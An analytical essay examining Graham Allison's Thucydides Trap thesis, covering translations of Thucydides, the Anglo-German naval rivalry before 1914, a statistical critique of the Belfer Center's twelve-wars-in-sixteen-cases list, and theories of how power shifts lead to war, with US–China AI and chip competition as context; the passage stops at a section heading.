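# The Thucydides Trap and the Anglo-German Precedent in US–China Technology and AI Rivalry

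## What is the Thucydides Trap, and why are Britain and Germany part of it?

The Thucydides Trap is Graham Allison's name for the stress, often ending in war, that arises when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling power, meaning the state that holds the leading position in some domain. Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, has China and the United States in mind. He took the name from Thucydides, the Athenian historian who attributed the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BCE to the growth of Athens and Sparta's fear of it. The phrase is also used outside universities. According to The Spectator, Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026 whether their countries could "transcend" the trap. Allison compares the US–China rivalry with older ones and regards Britain and Germany before 1914 as the closest match.

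### What Thucydides wrote

Sparta and Athens fought the Peloponnesian War from 431 to 404 BCE. Sparta was the leading land power in Greece and headed an alliance of mostly oligarchic cities. Athens was a democracy with an unmatched navy and an empire across the Aegean. Thucydides, an Athenian general whom his city exiled after a defeat, wrote *History of the Peloponnesian War*. In book 1, chapter 23, he separates the complaints each side made in public from what he thought was the real cause. In Richard Crawley's nineteenth-century translation (Thucydides, 1914), he writes that the growth of Athenian power and "the alarm which this inspired in Lacedaemon" (Sparta) "made war inevitable".

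The word "inevitable" comes from Crawley's translation. Thucydides uses the verb *anankasai*, "to compel", without an object, so a translator has to decide who was compelled to fight. In *Thucydides and International Relations*, the classicist Neville Morley chooses the Spartans. He prefers to say that Athens' growth frightened them and "compelled them to war", which allows that they may have had a choice and not seen it. Noonan (1992), in *Thucydides 1.23.6*, prefers the Greeks in general, meaning Athens, Sparta and their allies.

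Crawley's wording has some ancient support. Noonan notes that an ancient critic, Dionysius of Halicarnassus, already paraphrased the clause with a noun, writing that the Athenians, in becoming great, brought about a necessity of war. Noonan defends what he calls "practical inevitability". He rejects any force standing above human decisions. But he argues that by 431 distrust had passed a threshold beyond which the only alternative to fighting was to submit to a rival and lose one's freedom, and that cities that saw nothing evil in fighting as such would not have considered that an alternative at all. S. N. Jaffe (2017) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Risks and Rewards of Thucydides' History of the Peloponnesian War*. For Jaffe, the war became necessary when the two sides could no longer see any other course, and they may have been wrong about that.

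Both scholars attribute the inevitability to how Athenians and Spartans saw their situation, and neither reads the sentence as a general law about rising and ruling powers.

Other passages in Thucydides' *History* give Allison some support. Thucydides reports that when the Spartans voted for war, they were moved less by their allies' speeches than by fear of Athens' growing power. Yet he also describes them as slow to fight. He writes that they did little about Athens' growth for most of the preceding half-century, partly because of wars at home, and acted only once Athens had begun to encroach on their own alliance.

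In *Thucydides' Other "Traps"*, a case study for the US National War College, Alan Misenheimer (2019) traces Spartan mistrust back at least to 465 BC, when the Spartans abruptly sent home Athenian troops who had come to help after an earthquake. Sparta didn't declare war until 432, so a fear that had lasted more than thirty years cannot by itself explain why war came when it did. Misenheimer argues that war would not have broken out in 431 without fresh quarrels over lesser cities such as Corcyra and Potidaea, and that Athens and Sparta might have settled those quarrels if the old fear had not existed.

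He then lists what else Thucydides thought important, including leaders, allies and chance. The Spartans told Athens it might avert war by revoking a decree that barred Megara's traders from Athenian harbours and markets, but Pericles, the leading Athenian statesman, refused. Corinth, a Spartan ally with its own grievances, pushed a reluctant Sparta towards war, a point Morley also stresses. Bad information and private agendas also affected the later debates, above all the one in which the Athenians talked themselves into invading Sicily, with disastrous results. Misenheimer calls Allison's metaphor, at best, a "potentially misleading over-simplification". Morley is harsher, writing in the 2026 essay *Thucydides Traps* that the trap "exploits Thucydides' reputation rather than engages with his work". Jaffe, a former research assistant of Allison's, is kinder, and thinks a warning to both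 governments against gratuitous strategic errors is just what Thucydides would have given.

This dispute probably has less bearing on China and the United States than its intensity suggests. Allison's argument rests mainly on modern cases, so a loose translation from the Greek would not refute it. But if his critics are right, he can no longer cite Thucydides as an authority for the idea that a shift in power and the fear it causes are enough to explain a war.

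### From Wouk's lecture to Allison's book

The novelist Herman Wouk used a version of the term before Allison, who has said he coined it. In *Sadness and Hope*, a lecture at the US Naval War College, Wouk (1980) compared the Cold War with the hostility that grew between Athens and Sparta after they had beaten Persia, their common enemy, and asked how the world might break out of "this Thucydidean trap". He worried that nuclear-armed superpowers were still behaving like quarrelling Greek cities. Allison is concerned more narrowly with what happens when one state threatens to overtake another.

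In that second sense the phrase reached print in January 2011, according to Misenheimer, when the *New York Times* journalist David Sanger credited it to Allison in an article on a visit to Washington by Hu Jintao, then China's president. Allison used it himself in the *Financial Times* in 2012. The chapter by Allison (2014), in *The Thucydides's Trap*, appeared in *The Next Great War?*, a collection of essays on the roots of the First World War and the risk of a conflict between the United States and China. An essay in *The Atlantic* followed in September 2015, and in May 2017 came the book, *Destined for War: Can America and China Escape Thucydides's Trap?*

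The definition has stayed fairly stable. *The U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Allison's later summary of the book, defines the trap as "the dangerous dynamic" that occurs when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The *Atlantic* essay, republished as the Belfer Center's *The Thucydides Trap*, names two drivers. The rising power grows more conscious of its own importance and demands more say, while the ruling power becomes fearful and determined to defend the existing order. Under that stress, an event they could otherwise have contained, such as an accident or a third country's provocation, may set off a chain of reactions ending in a war that neither wanted. Allison counts sixteen such rivalries over the past five hundred years, twelve of which ended in war, and infers that a war between the United States and China in the coming decades is more likely than not.

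"War, however, is not inevitable", Allison wrote in the Belfer Center essay, pointing to the four rivalries that ended without one. In the later summary he says that confrontation and competition between the two countries are inevitable, but when he asks whether war is, he answers "No. To repeat: no." Allison complains that readers most often mistake the book for a prophecy, and he partly blames his publishers, who insisted on moving the question mark to the end of the subtitle. The thesis is conditional, since it holds that if leaders practise statecraft as usual, they should expect the usual result. The title *Destined for War* and the quotation from Crawley make that condition easy to miss. The rendering that Morley prefers, in which the Spartans felt they had no choice, would suit Allison's position better.

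### Britain and Germany

Allison's definition of the Thucydides Trap includes the Anglo-German case. His examples of a rising power and a ruling power are Athens and Sparta, Germany and Great Britain a century ago, and China and the United States today. *Thucydides and the Tragedy of Athens* (Maurer, 2017) quotes his book as calling Germany's challenge to Britain "the closest analogue to the current standoff".

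The German states united in 1871 under Prussian leadership, and the new empire's industry grew quickly. Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted a navy to match, and from 1898 the German parliament passed a series of laws to fund a battle fleet. Britain depended on command of the sea for its empire and its safety. In 1906 it introduced the dreadnought, a battleship armed entirely with big guns, which made older battleships obsolete. Both countries came to measure the naval race in dreadnoughts. Maurer writes that by 1908 British naval leaders were appealing for large increases in spending, and that a year later a panicked public, fearing a secret German plan to pull ahead, demanded a crash building programme from a Liberal government that would rather have spent the money on social reform. In the summer of 1914, a crisis in the Balkans widened into a European war. The German army attacked France through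 Belgium, and Britain declared war on Germany.

Allison draws on this case for two points in particular, the first about capability and intention. On New Year's Day 1907, Eyre Crowe, the Foreign Office's chief Germany watcher, delivered a memorandum on why Britain had grown so unfriendly to Germany. Allison follows Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, in reading Crowe as saying that German naval supremacy would threaten the British Empire whatever the Germans intended. The second point, which Allison makes in his Belfer Center essay, is that neither family ties nor economic interdependence is enough to prevent a war. He cites the funeral of King Edward VII in 1910, where the Kaiser told Theodore Roosevelt that war with Britain was unthinkable, since he had largely grown up there, and added, "I ADORE ENGLAND!"

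The comparison with Greece also predates Allison. Maurer quotes a memorandum in which Bernhard von Bülow, the German chancellor, advised patience while the fleet was still weak. Bülow told the Kaiser that Germany was in the position of the Athenians when they had to finish their Long Walls before the Spartans could stop them. Wilhelm replied that he had been using the same example for ten years. Morley recounts that by the time of the war, German writers had reversed the roles and cast Britain as Athens, the aggressive naval empire. Both versions have some merit, because Britain resembled Sparta as the established power and Athens as the maritime one. That is a reason to be a little wary of any scheme that gives each modern state one obvious ancient counterpart.

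### The United States and China

Allison's main evidence that a comparable shift is under way is China's economic growth. Measured by purchasing power, which adjusts for differences in prices, China's output rose from 10% of America's in 1980 to 101% in 2014. At market exchange rates, it rose from 7% to 60%, so whether China has already overtaken the United States depends on the measure used. Allison's 2015 essay already included technology, listing the fastest supercomputer and the largest smartphone market among twenty indicators on which it put China ahead. In the later summary, he named AI, hypersonic weapons and anti-satellite weapons among the military technologies through which China was eroding American advantages.

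AI has since become central to the rivalry, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American companies lead in this field, and Chinese developers are their nearest competitors. Training and running these models takes compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from advanced chips. The United States has tried to keep its lead through export controls, which are government limits on supplying listed goods and technologies to foreign users. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has revised the rules several times since. China has imposed its own export controls on minerals that chipmakers need. Some of those involved think the race leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, so they believe much more than market share is at stake.

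### A frequency, a cause and an analogy

People who invoke the trap usually make three claims. The first is that when a rising power has threatened to displace a ruling one, war has followed in most cases. The second is that the cause is the shift in power and the fear it produces. The third is that the United States and China stand today roughly where Britain and Germany stood before 1914.

These claims need different evidence, and any one of them could fail while the others held. The frequency depends on which rivalries one counts and how one codes their endings. Allison says he did not intend his list for statistical analysis, although he also quotes odds from it. Even a perfect count would not establish the cause, since twelve wars might follow twelve shifts in power and still have started over something else. Testing the causal claim means examining why particular governments chose to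 fight, as Misenheimer does for Sparta. The analogy depends on whether the two pairs of states are alike in the respects that mattered to the outcome. Allison recalls a classroom exercise in which the Harvard historian Ernest May would list at least six similarities and six differences. For AI, the differences need particular care, because chips and models would have to play the part that battleships played before 1914.

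## How did Allison arrive at twelve wars in sixteen cases, and what does the count show?

Allison takes his figure of twelve wars in sixteen rivalries from a list that researchers compiled at Harvard's Belfer Center, which he then directed. The Center put the list online in 2015 as the *Thucydides's Trap Case File* and recommended it again in May 2026 in a reading brief, *Applied History*.

### How the researchers built the list

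The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains the selection rule. The researchers looked for every case since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. The ruling power could dominate a region, as the Habsburgs did in sixteenth-century Europe, or a domain, as Britain did at sea in the nineteenth century. The balance of power had to shift rapidly towards the rising power. War meant a military conflict that killed at least 1,000 people a year, a threshold taken from the Correlates of War Project, an academic database of wars.

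The researchers found their cases by reading broad histories, not by measuring power. Their sources included Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, A. J. P. Taylor's *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe*, and surveys by the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Jack Levy. They noted each competition between a rising and a ruling power that they found in those books, then checked it against specialist accounts. They used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements among historians. The Center concedes that there is no agreed measure of national power, and its researchers were still gathering figures when they published the list. "Rising" and "ruling" therefore have the meanings these historians gave them, which may vary from one book to the next.

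Deferring to historians made it harder for Allison's team to invent cases that suited the thesis. But general histories probably give more space to rivalries that led to great wars than to ones that faded away, so a list drawn from them is likely to miss some cases in which one power overtook another without war.

| No. | Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Domain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
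| 1 | Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | Global empire and trade | No war |
| 2 | First half of 16th century | France | Habsburgs | Land power in western Europe | Wars, 1519–59 |
| 3 | 16th and 17th centuries | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Land power in central and eastern Europe, sea power in the Mediterranean | Wars between 1526 and 1699 |
| 4 | First half of 17th century | Habsburgs | Sweden | Land and sea power in northern Europe | Thirty Years' War (from 1630) |
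| 5 | Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Global empire, sea power and trade | Wars, 1652–74 |
| 6 | Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Great Britain | Global empire and European land power | Four wars between 1689 and 1763 |
| 7 | Late 18th and early 19th century | Great Britain | France | Land and sea power in Europe | Wars, 1792–1815 |
| 8 | Mid-19th century | France (land), Britain (sea) | Russia | Global empire, Central Asia, eastern Mediterranean | Crimean War, 1853–56 |
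| 9 | Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Land power in Europe | Franco-Prussian War, 1870–71 |
| 10 | Late 19th and early 20th century | China, Russia | Japan | Land and sea power in East Asia | Two wars, 1894–95 and 1904–5 |
| 11 | Early 20th century | Britain | United States | Global economy, naval power in the Western Hemisphere | No war |
| 12 | Early 20th century | Britain, supported by France and Russia | Germany | Land power in Europe, global sea power | First World War |
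| 13 | Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France, Britain | Germany | Land and sea power in Europe | Second World War, 1939–45 |
| 14 | Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | Land and sea power in Asia and the Pacific | Second World War, 1941–45 |
| 15 | 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | Global power | No war |
| 16 | 1990s–present | Britain, France | Germany | Political influence in Europe | No war |

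(For case 14 the Belfer Center gives the domain as Europe, evidently a slip, since its summary is about East Asia and the Pacific.)

### Judgement calls in the coding

A case in this list can be one war, several wars or part of a war. Case 6 covers four wars over 74 years. Case 10 combines two wars, ten years apart, that Japan fought against different opponents. Cases 13 and 14 divide the Second World War between them. Five of the sixteen cases list more than one ruling power.

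A country's label also changes from case to case. Russia is the rising power in the Crimean War, and two generations later it is one of the ruling powers that Japan challenges. By 1914 it supports the ruling power, although the Center's summary of that case also describes a "second Thucydidean dynamic" in which Germany fears a rising Russia. In *Thucydides' Trap* (2019), a commentary for RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, the political scientist Steve Chan, a persistent critic of the thesis, argues that Russia and Japan were both rising powers when they went to war in 1904.

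At least one of these choices works against Allison's argument. Portugal and Castile fought a war in the 1470s, shortly before the rivalry that the Center codes as peaceful. The researchers explain in a footnote that they regard the war as a Portuguese attempt to acquire Castile by inheritance, and so not as a case of the trap. A different reading could have raised the count to thirteen wars.

Splitting or merging cases changes the share that ended in war only slightly from Allison's 75%. Pairing each ruling power in cases 8, 10, 13 and 16 separately with its challenger gives 21 pairs, of which 16 went to war (76%). Combining cases 13 and 14 instead gives 11 wars in 15 cases (73%).

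Mixing regional with global contests is a more serious problem. The Center describes the domain as at least partly global in seven cases (1, 5, 6, 8, 11, 12 and 15), and four of those (57%) ended in war. The other nine cases concerned a single region, and eight of them (89%) ended in war. Allison is interested in the global kind, a contest for the leading position in the world. Seven cases are far too few to establish a real difference between the two kinds, but the overall figure of 75% averages contests that may not be comparable, and the regional ones raise it.

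### Cases that came, went or never appeared

Allison's list has changed over time. In a review of *Destined for War*, James MacDougall, a professor at the US National War College, reports that Allison cited 11 wars in 15 cases between 2012 and 2014, and 12 in 16 from 2015 (MacDougall, 2017). Between the 2015 *Atlantic* essay and the book, one peaceful case replaced another, so the count stayed the same. MacDougall also notes that the project's website listed fourteen further candidates, seven of which had led to war. Adding all of them would give 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63%.

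Those candidates cast doubt on the Center's claim that its sixteen cases are the "entire universe" of qualifying events. In the Center's defence, the second phase of the project uses a looser rule that admits regional challenges and lesser powers. But the original list already includes Sweden's challenge to the Habsburgs in northern Europe, so the boundary between the two phases is not obvious.

Critics have proposed other omissions. In an article on how the trap misleads, Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, points to economic overtakings that passed without war: Germany overtook Russia; Japan overtook Britain, France and Germany; and China has since overtaken all five. Freedman (2017), in *Destined for War*, a review by the British historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman, adds that a persistent pattern ought to cover China's rivalries with the Soviet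 Union and India too. Some of the missing cases are wars. Chan mentions Prussia's war with Austria in 1866 and the Spanish–American War of 1898. (He also lists the Crimean War as absent, but it is case 8.)

Counting each of Chan's peaceful overtakings as a case would add nine cases and bring the tally to 12 wars in 25. Adding the wars of 1866 and 1898 as well would make it 14 in 27, or about half.

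Allison could fairly object that when Japan's output passed Britain's, this did not threaten any position Britain still held. But whether a case counts then depends mostly on what "threatened" means. A rule that covers any large state overtaking another admits many peaceful cases. If the rule requires the established state to feel challenged, the researchers are choosing pairs that were already hostile, and a high rate of war among them is hardly surprising. Case 16 fits the stricter rule awkwardly, since Germany became more influential than Britain and France while all three were allies.

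### What sixteen cases can support

Even if every entry is right, sixteen is a small number. A Wilson interval is a standard way of putting a margin of error around a proportion from a small sample. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 16, the interval runs from 50.5% to 89.8%. The record is therefore compatible with an underlying rate of war anywhere from just over half to about nine in ten. If one war is recoded as peace, the interval becomes 44% to 86%, which includes rates at which peace is more likely than war. If war and peace were equally likely in each case, twelve or more wars would occur about 3.8% of the time. That is rare enough to count slightly in Allison's favour.

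Allison wants to use the sixteen cases to learn about a seventeenth, so he has to treat them as products of some process that is still operating. His count of 12 in 16 therefore has a margin of error, even if the list is complete. If he only wanted to describe the past, a complete list would have no sampling error.

The sixteen cases also violate the formula's assumption that they are independent. England or Britain takes part in eight of them and the Habsburgs in three. After losing to Charles V in case 2, Francis I of France sought an alliance with the Ottoman sultan, the challenger in case 3. Germany's defeat in case 12 led to the peace treaty that Hitler set out to overturn in case 13. When one outcome helps cause the next, sixteen cases provide less information than sixteen independent trials would, so the true interval must be wider than the one above, though it is hard to say by how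 much.

### The missing half of the table

Allison argues that a shift in power makes war more likely. Testing that claim requires comparing the rate of war in his cases with the rate among pairs of states that had no such shift. Adding more cases of shifting power would not solve this larger problem.

| | War | No war | Share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising power threatened a ruling power | 12 | 4 | 75% |
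| No such threat | Not counted | Not counted | Unknown |

Allison's count of twelve wars in sixteen cases, or 75%, doesn't show whether power shifts make war more likely, because it includes no cases without a power shift. A hypothetical comparison group might contain forty pairs of great powers, matched to the sixteen by period and length of time, in which neither threatened to displace the other. If ten of the forty went to war, the rate would be 25%, and power shifts would go with a threefold increase in risk. If thirty did, the rate would be 75%, and power shifts would make no difference. If thirty-six did, the rate would be 90%, and power shifts would appear safer. Allison's count would be the same in all three scenarios.

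Case 3 spans most of two centuries, and the Center codes it as war because the Ottomans and Habsburgs fought during at least part of that time. Over so long a period, two neighbouring empires might well have fought at some point whatever was happening to the balance of power between them. Yet Allison applies the share of cases that ended in war to the next few decades.

The Center does offer one fact that bears on the lower row. Of the 95 wars between states since 1816 in the Correlates of War list, six meet the Center's criteria. The other 89 must have had other origins, so a power transition is not a necessary condition for war in general. But many of those wars involved minor states, and the figure leaves out all the pairs that stayed at peace, so it cannot give the rate of war in the lower row. Claiming a complete set of cases doesn't help either, because the Center's set includes only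 power transitions, the upper row, even though the Center quotes a methods handbook as saying that selection bias does not arise when researchers study the entire universe of cases.

Chan makes a related argument from individual examples. China and the United States fought each other in Korea in 1950, long before anyone spoke of a power transition between them, and many transitions have passed without war. Jack Levy, whose survey of great-power wars was among the Center's sources, accepts that power transitions are neither necessary nor sufficient for war. But in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a discussion of Chan's work, he adds that this "does not preclude very strong probabilistic relationships". Levy is surely right. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but it makes the disease more likely. Counterexamples therefore can't settle whether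 power transitions make war more likely. That requires comparing the rates of war with and without a power transition, and Allison gives only the first.

A comparison of rates would still not show what caused the difference, because a third factor might accompany both rising power and war. In *Destined for Competition*, published in The Strategy Bridge, Declan Sullivan uses the same sixteen cases to propose that this factor is territorial expansion. He finds that in eleven of the twelve cases that ended in war, the rising power or both powers had recently been expanding their territory, usually by force. In the twelfth, the long contest between Britain and France, the ruling power was expanding. On this reading, states fight because one of them is seizing land, and their relative growth matters less.

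Sullivan's explanation fits the record at least as well as Allison's does, but he needs separate explanations for some cases. He discounts Spain's conquest of Granada, just before its settlement with Portugal, because the Portuguese saw a small Muslim state as a legitimate target. He calls US expansion mild by the standards of the time, although the United States seized Spanish colonies in 1898. He uses nuclear weapons to explain why Soviet expansion did not bring war. His argument is most useful for showing that sixteen loosely coded cases can fit more than one theory.

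### The two cases since 1945

Twelve of the fourteen earlier cases ended in war, but neither of the two since 1945 did. If two cases were picked at random from the sixteen, the chance that both were peaceful would be one in twenty, so the split is suggestive. But it is the kind of pattern one notices after looking at the data, and two cases without a war are compatible with a wide range of underlying rates (the Wilson interval is 0% to 66%).

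Freedman thinks the older cases, such as fifteenth-century Portugal, have little to teach because people then thought differently about war and power. He finds the Cold War the most relevant precedent, and suspects that nuclear weapons helped keep the peace. If he is right, the sample for a nuclear-armed United States and China is close to a single case, which is too little to support either the 75% figure or confidence that peace will hold. Nor do the two peaceful cases suggest a common reason for peace. The Center attributes Germany's acceptance after 1990 to its economic integration with its neighbours and its decision not to build armed forces to match its wealth, and neither was true of the Soviet Union.

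### The New York University replication

Graduate students and faculty at New York University have tried to repeat Allison's count. The team reports on its website, last updated in September 2025, that it used the same research question, hypothesis, variables, method and literature as the Belfer Center. It found 21 cases, but before calculating a rate it removed the Habsburgs against France, England against the Habsburgs and France, and Great Britain against France. The team thought these three conflicts were mainly religious, monarchical or dynastic, and therefore not relevant to the United States and China.

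| List | Cases before exclusions | Cases kept | Wars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU | 21 | 18 | 12 | 66.7% |
| Belfer Center, cut in a similar way | 16 | 14 | 10 | 71.4% |

NYU describes the Harvard rate as the higher of the two, but a five-point gap is too small to be meaningful with so few cases. The Wilson intervals are 44% to 84% for the NYU list and 45% to 88% for the shortened Harvard list, and both now extend below 50%.

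The exclusions are open to question. The team removed cases 2 and 6 from Harvard's list but kept the Ottoman and Swedish ones. Yet the Belfer Center describes Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden raising money across Europe as the champion of the Protestants, and the Ottoman–Habsburg conflict opened with a disputed succession in Hungary. Case 6, which the team dropped, includes the Seven Years' War, which Britain and France fought partly over trade and colonies. The Franco-Prussian War, which the team kept, began with a quarrel over a German prince's candidacy for the Spanish throne. Removing the Ottoman and Swedish cases too would leave 8 wars in 12, or 67%. But if religion and dynasty disqualify wars, they should presumably also disqualify the peace between Portugal and Spain, in which the pope arbitrated between two Catholic crowns, and removing that case would bring the share back up to 73%. Such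 cuts move the figure by a few points in either direction, depending on how one reads each war.

This is a student and faculty project that stays close to the original. Rereading the same histories with the same definitions can show that Harvard did not miscount badly, but not that the definitions are sound. The NYU team itself complains that Harvard never properly defined "ruling" and "rising", and argues that the quality of relations between the two states would be a better outcome to study than war. The team hypothesizes that the likelihood of war *increases* when a rising power threatens a ruling one, but it too collected only cases in which that happened, so the lower row of the table, for cases without such a threat, stays empty.

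The NYU team also found two cases in the most recent period, which it calls post-Westphalian, and neither ended in war. It attributes this to a rules-based order that gives states other ways to pursue their aims, and expects any conflict between the United States and China to involve economic pressure, cyber operations or at worst a proxy war. Two cases are weak evidence for this view, though it may well be right.

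### Allison's reply

Allison anticipated much of this. In an appendix to his book called "Seven Straw Men", he answers objections that he thinks misrepresent him. The fifth is that the case file is too small to support claims about laws or regularities. Allison agrees, and writes that his purpose is "to explore a phenomenon", not to propose "iron laws" or offer a data set for statisticians.

Richard Hanania, a political scientist who opposes an interventionist American foreign policy, calls this "remarkable" in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*. He faults Allison's set of cases for unclear definitions, omitted variables and selection bias. He says the complaint was that the cases offer no guidance about the United States and China at all, and that nobody serious had accused Allison of proposing iron laws. Allison did draw guidance from the cases, writing in the *Atlantic*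 essay that, "judging by the historical record", war between the two countries was more likely than not. Hanania compares presenting figures and then declining to meet statisticians' standards to making an argument about genetics and asking biologists not to judge it.

Hanania has the stronger argument, though he overstates his conclusion. The sixteen cases can be worth reading even if they aren't a sample. They might show a policymaker how an embargo led to an attack that Washington had not expected, as in 1941, or how far Britain went to avoid a quarrel with the United States. Allison's reply justifies using the cases this way, but it doesn't justify his claim that war is "more likely than not", which is a statement about probability that he supports in that sentence only with the historical record.

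A forecaster can sensibly start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases, but must then adjust for what is particular about the case at hand. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, distinguishes the probability of a class of events from the probability of a single event, and says that moving from the first to the second demands considerable caution. For the trap, the base rate of war might be anywhere from about a half to three-quarters, depending on which of the lists above one accepts, before any adjustment for nuclear weapons or other factors.

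Freedman thinks Allison paints a bleak picture to persuade governments to act, and points out that he had done so before. In 2004 Allison's considered judgement was that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the following decade was "more likely than not", but no such attack came. This is an understandable way to write about such large dangers. But both forecasts apply only if governments don't change course, so when the disaster doesn't happen, Allison can always say that they did.

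## How is a shift in power supposed to lead to war?

Allison attributes the danger of war to the "structural stress" that a shift in power causes, but he doesn't specify which state attacks, at what point in the shift, or why its leaders prefer fighting to a deal. In his RSIS commentary, Steve Chan objects that Allison's account doesn't connect changes in the balance of power to leaders' decisions. In the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, the political scientist Yuan-kang Wang defends Allison on several points but still regards the trap as "at best a heuristic device", an aid to thinking.

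Other scholars have given more specific answers. Power transition theorists expect the rising state to attack, because it resents the existing order and has become strong enough to change it. Theorists of preventive war expect the declining state to attack, because it would rather fight now than later, when it expects to be weaker. Chan adds that emotions could push either side toward war. A government trying to avoid war needs to know which explanation is right, because concessions that would satisfy a resentful rising state might not calm a frightened declining one.

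### Power transition theory

A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He pictured states as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it and many weaker states at the bottom. The dominant state makes rules that benefit itself and its allies, so most powerful states are content with them. The danger comes from a great power that has grown strong and believes the rules give it less than it now deserves. It can do little about this while it is much weaker than the dominant state, but war becomes likely as it nears parity, which Organski's successors set at 80% of the dominant state's power. Many realists hold the opposite view, that a balance of power keeps the peace, and Chan points out that the two views cannot both be right.

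According to the power transition theorist J. Patrick Rhamey, parity and dissatisfaction with the international order each make war more likely, and the risk is highest when both are present, but war is never certain. By one estimate, American output passed Britain's between 1875 and 1880, yet the two countries stayed at peace. Power transition theorists explain this by arguing that the Americans were satisfied with the British-led order and only wanted a larger share of its benefits.

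Satisfaction is hard to measure, however. Researchers have tried using a state's borrowing costs and comparing its alliances with those of the dominant state. Jack Levy reports that each attempt has drawn serious objections and that most tests of the theory leave satisfaction out. Without an independent measure, researchers may call a rising state satisfied just because it hasn't fought. Rhamey warns against doing this with China, whose restraint over Taiwan he attributes to the difficulty of an invasion. Whether two states have reached parity also depends on the measure used. Rhamey notes that a widely used index of national capabilities puts China ahead of the United States from the late 1990s, a ranking hardly anyone accepts.

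Power transition theorists also disagree about when war comes. In 1958 Organski expected the challenger to attack *before* it overtook the dominant state, to speed up its rise. He based this on a handful of cases from the 1930s. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler studied the question more thoroughly and concluded that the challenger attacked *after* overtaking. Twenty years later, another book from the same school reported that the risk of war rises before the overtaking and falls after it. Levy considers the matter unresolved.

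The weakness of the 1958 version is that a challenger that attacks while still weaker will probably lose, and if it is growing faster than its rival, it has good reason to wait. Organski himself called such an attack foolish. The 1980 version avoids this problem but raises another, because a state that has already overtaken its rival can often get what it wants without fighting. Rhamey replies that the timing is a question for further research and that the theory's core claim is only that parity raises the probability of war. That is a reasonable defence of a correlation, but explaining why governments fight requires knowing which government attacks and what it hopes to gain. Levy has argued that the theory lacks an account of bargaining that would explain this.

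### Allison's debt to Organski

Some power transition scholars think Allison has repackaged their work. Tadeusz Kugler writes that Allison's book can look like a popular rewriting of *The War Ledger*, with almost the same national examples but without citations to the data or the research that followed. He adds that *The War Ledger* cites Allison's earlier work and that Allison knew Organski personally. Rhamey describes the trap as a small part of power transition theory, retold without its causal reasoning. Levy, who often criticizes the theory, is also surprised that Allison's project does not acknowledge it.

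Wang thinks the two are less alike than this suggests. Organski names the challenger as the attacker, whereas Allison allows for either side, as he must, since in the war that gave the trap its name Sparta, the ruling power, moved first. For Wang a closer relative is Robert Gilpin's theory of hegemonic war, from 1981. In Gilpin's account, a state's power outgrows its prestige, its territory and its say over the rules. The rivals gather allies into two camps, tension builds, and a crisis or an accident sets off a war. This does sound like Allison. (Gilpin cited Organski only once, in a footnote, so Organski's followers had reason to feel neglected well before 2017.)

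The complaint about credit seems fair, but Allison's omission of satisfaction matters more. Organski's followers can, in principle, distinguish the United States from Germany before either rivalry ends, because they hold that a satisfied rising power is not very dangerous. Allison puts both in the same list and has to explain the different outcomes afterwards. But until power transition scholars agree on how to measure satisfaction, their advantage over him is mostly theoretical.

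### Attack by the declining state

Delay hurts the dominant state if it lets a challenger grow stronger. Levy has argued since the 1980s that a state in relative decline may therefore attack first, while it can still block its rival's rise. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) places Dale Copeland's work from 2000 in the same line of argument. In Monteiro and Debs's summary, a powerful state that expects a large and rapid shift in power may start a war to prevent its own decline.

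Some historical evidence supports this view. A. J. P. Taylor, whose diplomatic history the Belfer Center's researchers used, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. That is one historian's sweeping judgement, but it fits at least one of the Center's cases well, the Crimean War, which Wang describes as a preventive war by Britain and France, the ruling powers, against a rising Russia.

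Power transition theorists are sceptical that a dominant state would start a preventive war. Some argue that this would be foolish, because the state would break its own rules and unsettle the allies who benefit from them. Levy finds this unpersuasive, because allies who like the existing order should worry more about a new power replacing it than about a broken norm. He also doubts that such concerns are what usually hold a declining state back. Rhamey relies instead on a 2003 study by Douglas Lemke, which found that dominant states were less likely to strike first than challengers were to attack after a transition. Levy thinks both camps have given far too little attention to the basic question of who starts these wars and when.

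### Status, fear and resentment

Chan suggests that emotions could explain how a shift in power can lead to a decision to fight. Besides fear, he lists envy, anger, resentment, arrogance and desperation. He also draws on prospect theory, a psychological theory that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. This would explain why leaders of a declining state might gamble on a war they could easily lose. Status matters to both sides, since a rising state may want recognition for its own sake and a declining one may fight to keep its rank.

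Levy finds this mechanism plausible, most likely in combination with others. It helps explain why some rising states attack too early and some declining ones take desperate risks, both of which are otherwise puzzling. Rhamey also cites some statistical support, from research in which states with less status than their power would suggest took part in more conflicts.

Chan unfairly accuses Allison of ignoring every emotion except fear. As Wang points out, Allison describes overconfidence, anxiety and arrogance in both Athens and Sparta. This mechanism is probably the closest of them all to what Allison means by structural stress. It is also the hardest to test, because historians can find pride and resentment in almost any rivalry, including those that stayed peaceful.

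### Why the two sides can't make a deal

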